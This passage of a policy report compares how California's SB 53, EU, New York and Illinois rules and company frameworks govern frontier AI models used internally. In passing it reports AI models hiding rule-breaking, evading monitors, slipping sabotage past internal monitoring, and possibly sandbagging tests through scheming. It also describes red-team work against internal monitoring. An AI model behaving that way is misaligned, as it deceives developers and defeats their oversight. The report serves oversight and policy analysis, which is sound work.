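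However, the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The law sets no minimum standard for safeguards and doesn't define "extensively", so a company could describe a fairly weak review and comply by carrying it out.

### What the state learns, and when

Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, unless it chooses "another reasonable schedule" and tells the office in writing. The office already has an online portal for these summaries, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

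The phrase "any assessment" makes this duty depend on the company's framework. A company that has promised to assess internal use every quarter should have something to report each time, while one that has promised to do so only "where appropriate" may have much less to send.

The law exempts the summaries from public-records requests and requires the office to limit access to staff who specifically need the information. From 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymised information about safety incidents, but the law does not require a similar report about internal use.

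If a company's staff and agents used a new model from March to September but the company never released it, California would not require a public transparency report, which is due only when a company releases a model. The company would still have to follow its framework and send summaries of its assessments to the state. A few state officials might therefore know about the risks by June, but the public might never hear of them.

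Developers have less time to report incidents. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the definition requires actual harm, but a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, even without harm, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

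This part could apply to internal agents, though companies have considerable room to interpret it. In rare cases, early versions of Claude Mythos Preview tried to hide that they had broken a rule, which looks like deception outside a test. The developer is the first to judge whether these cases showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

### The European, New York and Illinois rules

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Code is stronger than SB 53 in one respect, because signatories commit to having adequate safeguards as well as describing them. Measure 5.1, quoted in a Future of Life Institute comparison of company frameworks, requires safeguards to be "appropriate along the entire model lifecycle" and to keep systemic risks acceptable. Commitment 6 requires adequate cybersecurity over the same period.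 A model's lifecycle starts well before release, so both provisions should cover internal use.

For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI says it will update its report on a model "as appropriate" if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk. One of its examples is that the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". For its most capable models, it will also decide every six months whether an update is needed. xAI's June framework has almost the same phrase about integrations, so both companies probably adapted it from the Code.

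A company could write a document for Europe that is more explicit about internal use. METR (2025) drafted a template that covers models a company develops, puts on the market "or use[s]". The template has a separate section on risk reports for internal use.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of these laws, found that the more demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had passed. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), New York will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days from the discovery of an incident.

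Illinois adds annual independent audits for large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits could matter more for internal use than for public release, because customers can notice some failures in a released model but outsiders are unlikely to notice that a company skipped an internal review.

### How OpenAI narrows the subject

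OpenAI says in the introduction to its compliance document that its risk processes apply to the covered models it has released. They apply to internal models only "in some cases", which it does not specify, and only to the risk that a model gets around oversight. This resembles SB 53 but is narrower in two ways. The statute refers to the internal use of a company's frontier models without limiting this to "some cases", and it gives getting around oversight as one example of a risk, while OpenAI covers only that risk. Under that wording, the processes would not cover an employee who used an internal model to plan an attack, because the model would not be getting around oversight.

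OpenAI has a partial defence. Elsewhere in the document, it defines systemic risk to include harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. It also describes staff screening, monitoring for unusual activity, and restricted access to unreleased models, all of which reduce the risk from employees. SB 53 requires a company only to describe how it approaches the risk, so OpenAI could argue that these controls are its approach.

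That defence would be stronger if OpenAI had made the argument in the document, as Google does in explaining why its misuse safeguards exempt internal use. OpenAI's scope sentence leaves out the same risk without giving a reason. As worded, OpenAI's document covers less than the law does, though only a court could decide whether it breaks the law.

By November 2026, OpenAI was applying the same cyber and biology filters to its employees as to the public. It could easily close the gap by adding this to the document.

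### Loss-of-control tiers

OpenAI's compliance document also includes tiers for loss of control, which its voluntary framework lacks. OpenAI uses "loss of control" to mean the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

| Tier | Ability to do work | Ability to evade oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex, multi-step tasks, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow situations with heavy prompting |
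| 2 | Has about the same effect as a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion |

These tiers suit internal use better than most thresholds, because a company's main protection against its own agents is being able to notice what they are doing. Tier 3 also marks the point at which monitoring is no longer enough. Google removed its threshold for that point from its framework in April.

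Each tier combines two abilities that need not develop together. A model might do research as well as an expert without ever having evaded a monitor. Such a model would be past Tier 1 in one column but not in the other, and OpenAI does not explain how it would classify the model. OpenAI calls the tiers "exploratory" except for risks related to AI self-improvement.

OpenAI also attaches no specific safeguards to any tier. One of its examples for Tier 2 is a model that can insert hidden flaws that survive expert review. In September, OpenAI found that Astra sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors when told to try. This doesn't show that Astra can do so reliably, but it is close enough to the Tier 2 example that readers would want to know what OpenAI would do differently at that tier.

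### Approval for internal use

OpenAI writes that a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use (where applicable)" if the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. OpenAI must then document why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. The document draws on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and, when available, outside experts.

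The written justification has practical uses. For example, if OpenAI recorded that a model was safe because its agents had no access to training code, giving them that access should lead the company to reassess the risk. Investigators could also read the document after an incident.

The approval requirement is less firm, because OpenAI does not say who gives approval or that staff must wait for it before using a model. The phrase "continued development and internal use" could describe use that has already begun. When the risk is too high, "the model is not deployed" without further safeguards. If OpenAI means deployment in the statute's sense, this would stop a release but not use by staff. The reference to approval implies that internal use should stop too, but a clause meant to be enforceable should say so explicitly.

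### The other companies' documents

Anthropic says its compliance document covers cyberattacks, weapons, and "the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control", and includes tiers for assessing models. Anthropic (2026) later added harmful manipulation to the list. Sabotage is largely an internal risk, as Anthropic has argued in its reports. In its public summaries of the document, Anthropic names this risk but does not describe any step staff must complete before using a model.

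Google's single framework has the clearest procedure, a rule for approving high-risk internal deployments. Google also promises to assess at least once a year whether it has followed the framework.

| Company and document | What it adds on internal use | Beyond the legal wording? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Written justification for accepting the risk, with conditions that would undermine it | Yes, but with a narrower scope |
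| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Tiered assessment of sabotage and loss of control, by Anthropic's description | Partly |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Approval before some high-risk internal deployments | Yes |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | A definition of internal deployment, regular risk assessments, and summaries to authorities "as appropriate" | Partly; the summaries mostly repeat California's duty |
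| xAI, June 2026 framework | Risk must be acceptable before "use" of a model | Little; no procedure specific to staff or agents |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | No passage that names internal use | No |

Microsoft's position depends on whether it has trained a model above California's computing threshold and which document it relies on for compliance. If it relies on this document, it has not clearly addressed a topic that the law requires it to cover.

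### Which promises a regulator can enforce

Only California's Attorney General can sue under these provisions of SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest company subject to it. The larger difficulty is finding violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

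Whistleblowers are probably the most important of these for internal use. SB 53 specifically protects employees who tell the Attorney General about violations or serious dangers, but only if they are responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without that responsibility who saw an agent tampering with a monitor would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

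The first public dispute over compliance concerned OpenAI's rule on misalignment safeguards. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the watchdog Midas Project accused the company of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. Although the dispute was about a release, it concerned the rule that explicitly covers large-scale internal deployment.

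OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. It called its wording "ambiguous" but said it was confident it had complied with the law. The company had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and expert judgment. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working autonomously. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

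The watchdog had a good point about timing, since OpenAI could have clarified the rule before releasing the model. But the dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a vague promise. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a company can often defend one reading of an ambiguous clause as reasonable.

A similar complaint would now be harder to bring. Since May, OpenAI's designated framework under SB 53 has been its Frontier Governance Framework, which doesn't contain the rule about High cybersecurity models. The two documents differ considerably on internal use.

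| Matter | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal models covered | Significant agents, whatever computing power went into them | Models above the legal thresholds, "in some cases" |
| Trigger for misalignment safeguards | High cyber ability and large-scale internal deployment | No specific trigger |
| Loss of control | Related abilities studied without thresholds | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
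| Required result | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | Acceptable remaining risk and a written justification |

The Attorney General would still have two arguments for enforcing the voluntary document. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that definition. OpenAI also says that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". But OpenAI has clearly stated which document it offers for compliance, and a court might accept that choice.

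The other argument, which applies whichever document counts, is that the law forbids any materially false or misleading statement about how a company manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI therefore could not safely claim to follow an internal rule it was ignoring, and the same applies to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. But a company that sincerely makes a promise and later changes its mind has not necessarily made a false statement. If Anthropic missed its 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of a risky internal model, the state would probably have a case only if Anthropic had made the same promise in its compliance document or misled people about missing the deadline.

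## What outside reviewers found missing

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, which Apollo Research published in April 2025, stated that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". This was slightly too strong, because OpenAI's second framework, released the same month, already covered significant agents used only inside the company. Apollo acknowledged this in a footnote, where it also noted that Anthropic's policy had a few lines about employees and insiders.

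Apollo reviewed more than 20 American and European laws and bills, as well as the rules for other dangerous work, such as handling biological agents and developing new pesticides. It used these to draw up a list of what an AI company should do before using a powerful model internally. Apollo did not examine company frameworks in detail, so the list is more useful as a standard for judging them than as evidence of what they contained.

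### What Apollo asked for

Apollo wanted companies to test their most advanced models before anyone inside the company used them. It emphasized tests for scheming most, which means secretly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. A scheming model could deliberately do badly on a test of its knowledge of biological weapons, so a company that has not checked for scheming cannot fully trust its other test results. If a model could scheme or evade control, the company would apply safeguards it had chosen in advance or, in the most extreme case, not use the model at all.

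Apollo recommended two further documents. An internal usage policy would say which employees and AI systems may use a model, and for what. Security researchers with clearance might get full access and the sales team little or none, and permissions would narrow as models became more capable. An oversight framework would cover enforcement. One team would run the tests, and a separate board would decide whether the company could use the model. Apollo thought a board of outside experts would have fewer conflicts of interest than a board of employees, and that government officials might eventually take on the role.

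Some suggestions were specific. A company might cap the share of critical code that a model writes by itself, and it should ensure that no employee can run a large, unmonitored fine-tuning job. By the time a model could replace a top AI researcher, its weights might need at least SL4 protection on RAND's scale. Apollo also wanted selected government agencies to receive a system card before internal use began.

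The demand to finish testing before any internal use looks weaker now than it did in 2025. Apollo saw two ways to find out whether a model was dangerous inside a company: testing it first, or learning when something went wrong. But OpenAI and Anthropic have since found serious problems through limited, monitored use that their tests had missed. This doesn't weaken the case for an independent board, and none of the main frameworks gives such a board the decision on internal use.

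### Counting clauses and grading them

Other reviewers have examined the frameworks themselves, but their headline results do not include a separate score for internal deployment.

For the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR looked for nine elements in twelve frameworks and quoted the passages where it found them. Its most prominent results for internal use were that eleven frameworks covered weight security, nine covered halting deployment, and eight covered halting development. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft each had all nine elements.

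METR counted nine frameworks that say when or how often the company will test its models, but it did not count how many require a test before internal use. Some passages it quoted show that a framework can include a safeguard that may not apply to the company's own staff. G42 wrote its deployment safeguards for "products deployed externally". Magic said automated detection of misuse "may also apply for internal usage".

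Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), working with the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, used a much harsher method in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the same twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The finding most relevant to internal deployment was that safeguards against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", because companies mostly described open research questions instead of measures.

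The newest large comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The Institute collected evidence up to 3 June and gave it to seven independent experts, who graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks and existential safety. The existential safety area includes an indicator for whether a company monitors and controls its models during internal use. To do well on that indicator, a company needs concrete plans tied to capability thresholds. Research without a plan to apply it does not count.

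| Company | Elements METR found, out of nine | Grade for safety frameworks | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 9 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | C | D |
| Meta | 9 | C- | F |
| xAI | 6 | D | F |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F |

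The experts graded each area as a whole and chose their own weights, so readers cannot tell how much internal monitoring contributed to a D+ or an F. Research output, support for outside researchers and a company's general strategy also counted towards the existential-safety grade.

### Why the verdicts differ

Reviews of OpenAI's framework are the easiest to compare, because its text has not changed since April 2025. METR found every element it was looking for. The Institute's panel gave the framework a C+, on a scale where a C means a basic framework without clear thresholds or detail on governance. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) is harsher. It sorts provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage or allow something, and concludes that OpenAI requests tests for a small minority of risks, demands none, and allows the chief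 executive to approve dangerous systems alone.

The point about the chief executive matters especially for internal use, because customers and journalists would not see the decision. But hardly any voluntary policy could pass a test that requires guarantees, so the test cannot show whether OpenAI's rules for its own staff are better or worse than Amazon's.

The reviewers also had different standards for accountability. METR counted stated intentions to set up oversight, so it found some accountability in all twelve frameworks. Stelling and colleagues looked for particular arrangements and found far fewer. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. These results can both be right, because a company that says its board will receive updates has some accountability even if nobody has the job of checking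 whether staff followed the rules.

Reviewers disagree about whether Google's framework commits it to halting development. METR credited version 3.0 with a halt condition because Google listed the circumstances in which it would consider a model's risk acceptable for further development, which METR took to mean that development must otherwise stop. The Future of Life Institute looked for an explicit promise and traced how it was dropped. In 2024, Google wrote that "we would put on hold further deployment or development" if a model outpaced its safeguards. In February 2025, Google wrote that a response plan "may involve" doing so, and the Institute found no such commitment in versions 3.0 and 3.1.

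The Institute's reading of version 3.0 is better, because that version gave those circumstances only as examples. METR's reading fits version 3.1 better, because Google dropped that qualification. Even so, readers have to infer that Google would stop.

The Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

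This conclusion is fair for Anthropic, but the evidence for the others is more mixed. For OpenAI, the Institute compared the current halt on development with the 2023 limit on deployment, which is a different restriction. The better evidence is that the 2023 version required safeguards to lower a model's risk score before development could continue. For Meta, the Institute emphasised the company's current, softer heading for Critical models, but the text beneath it still forbids further development until the safeguards work.

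Some differences come from the dates. METR counts eight companies with conditions for halting development, including Anthropic and Meta, which have since rewritten the relevant clauses. The Institute's grading sheets quote xAI's framework from August 2025, although xAI had already published a newer one. The Institute's D for xAI therefore does not reflect xAI's June 2026 promise, which covers the use of a model as well as its release.

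### Credit for what companies do

A company can also have good safety practices but a poor framework, or no framework at all. Z.ai told the Institute that it keeps records of all internal use for at least 30 days, analyses them for abnormal activity and monitors suspicious outputs live. If accurate, that is more than many companies with frameworks have promised. The experts gave Z.ai some credit, but it still received a D- for frameworks because it has published none, and outsiders cannot check its answers.

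Stelling and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring only written commitments. They warn that a company's commitments may not match what it does, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Their method is easier to repeat and harder for companies to influence with flattering questionnaire answers, but it would miss most of the monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic have added since 2025.

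Neither method can show whether a safeguard works, because that requires someone to attack it. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities that reading Anthropic's policy could not have uncovered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standard audit exists.

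### Which gaps have closed

| What reviewers asked for | What companies or lawmakers have done since | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit coverage of internal use | Google extended its reviews to it in September 2025; Meta defined it in April 2026 | Amazon and Microsoft do not name it |
| Tests before staff use a model | Anthropic and OpenAI now hold reviews; Google requires approval for some high-risk uses | Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks do not require their reviews |
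| Rules on who may use a model internally | Anthropic recommends a usage policy that binds even the chief executive | A promise to adopt one |
| Independent oversight | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside review of a Risk Report | An independent decision before internal use begins |
| Information for governments | California receives summaries of internal risk assessments | A duty to inform officials before internal use begins |
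| Measurable thresholds | Meta published test scores that trigger further assessment | Numbers for most other thresholds |

The table makes the companies look better than the fine print does. The Institute quotes Anthropic's compliance framework, which applies mainly to models the company has released. Some internal uses may go through the same process, while others fall under separate procedures "that are in development". OpenAI limits its compliance document similarly.

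OpenAI also told the Institute that it has no written policy of notifying any outside authority if tests show that an unreleased model exceeds its limit for acceptable risk. Google said it aims to share information with governments in that case. If a model is never released, such a notification might be the only warning outsiders receive.

### Whether internal use needs its own rules

Reviewers broadly agree that internal use needs more oversight but disagree about what kind. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of American and European rules, argues that using a model internally should trigger the same safety and security requirements as offering a comparable one to customers. Such a rule would be simple to write and would close some obvious gaps, such as Google's ability to exempt its staff from safeguards against misuse.

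Treating internal deployment the same as external deployment would not be enough, though. A filter that blocks customers' questions about nerve agents does not stop a coding agent from quietly weakening a security monitor. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that frameworks for external deployment may fail to address the risks of internal use. It proposes a single standard for companies' risk reports that would meet requirements in California, New York and the European Union. It also defines internal use more broadly than most, including released models when staff use a version with greater abilities, wider access or fewer filters. A rule that covered only unreleased models would not apply when an employee gives a released model permission to edit training code.

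In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that companies disclose information about a model's capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. They also consider the risks of disclosing each kind, and suggest that companies could put some information in public system cards and some in private reports to regulators. Information about use is probably the most neglected of the four. Test scores alone would not distinguish a company that uses its model to answer questions from one that lets an equally capable model run experiments overnight.

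The study of regulation warned in January 2026 that the most capable systems might stay inside companies, where oversight is weakest. The concern became less hypothetical in the first half of 2026, when, according to the Future of Life Institute, AI systems crossed thresholds that companies themselves judged too consequential for release without strong restrictions. The institute's main example was Anthropic's Mythos.

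### How the developers answer

The companies have mostly answered such criticism in their policy documents and in the Institute's questionnaire, which five of the nine companies returned. Anthropic mainly argues that fixed rules become outdated. Its own experience supports this, since its tests for ruling out automated research stopped working once models could do long software tasks. Some critics accept part of the argument. The study of regulation lists static requirements for constantly changing systems among the gaps in current law, and Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

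But the argument explains only some of the gaps. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion. The difference was largest in governance, where it would score 75% against a median of 20%. Naming the person who approves internal use, or having auditors check that the approval happened, does not become outdated when models improve.

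Flexibility also makes it hard to tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies publish a list of changes with reasons for each. Anthropic does this, which is how outsiders know that it narrowed its security standard days before first applying it.

The other common answer is that developers do more in practice than their frameworks say. OpenAI has the best evidence for this. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, it cited only its rules for Critical models. In the 2026 survey, it described using a strong reasoning model to review the full record of its internal coding agents' work, including their written reasoning and every tool call, and to alert the company to suspicious actions. It also said that High cyber capability made internal deployment itself a risk. But it again reported that outside testers had finished only after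 broad internal use had begun.

Developers can also fall short of what their frameworks say. When asked how far they had implemented their frameworks, Google answered "fully", Anthropic and Meta answered "substantially", and OpenAI, a year after publishing version 2, said implementation was still in progress. Anthropic said that its safeguards for internal use depended on the product, the type of harm and the purpose. That answer gives outside reviewers nothing to check, though the approach may well be right.
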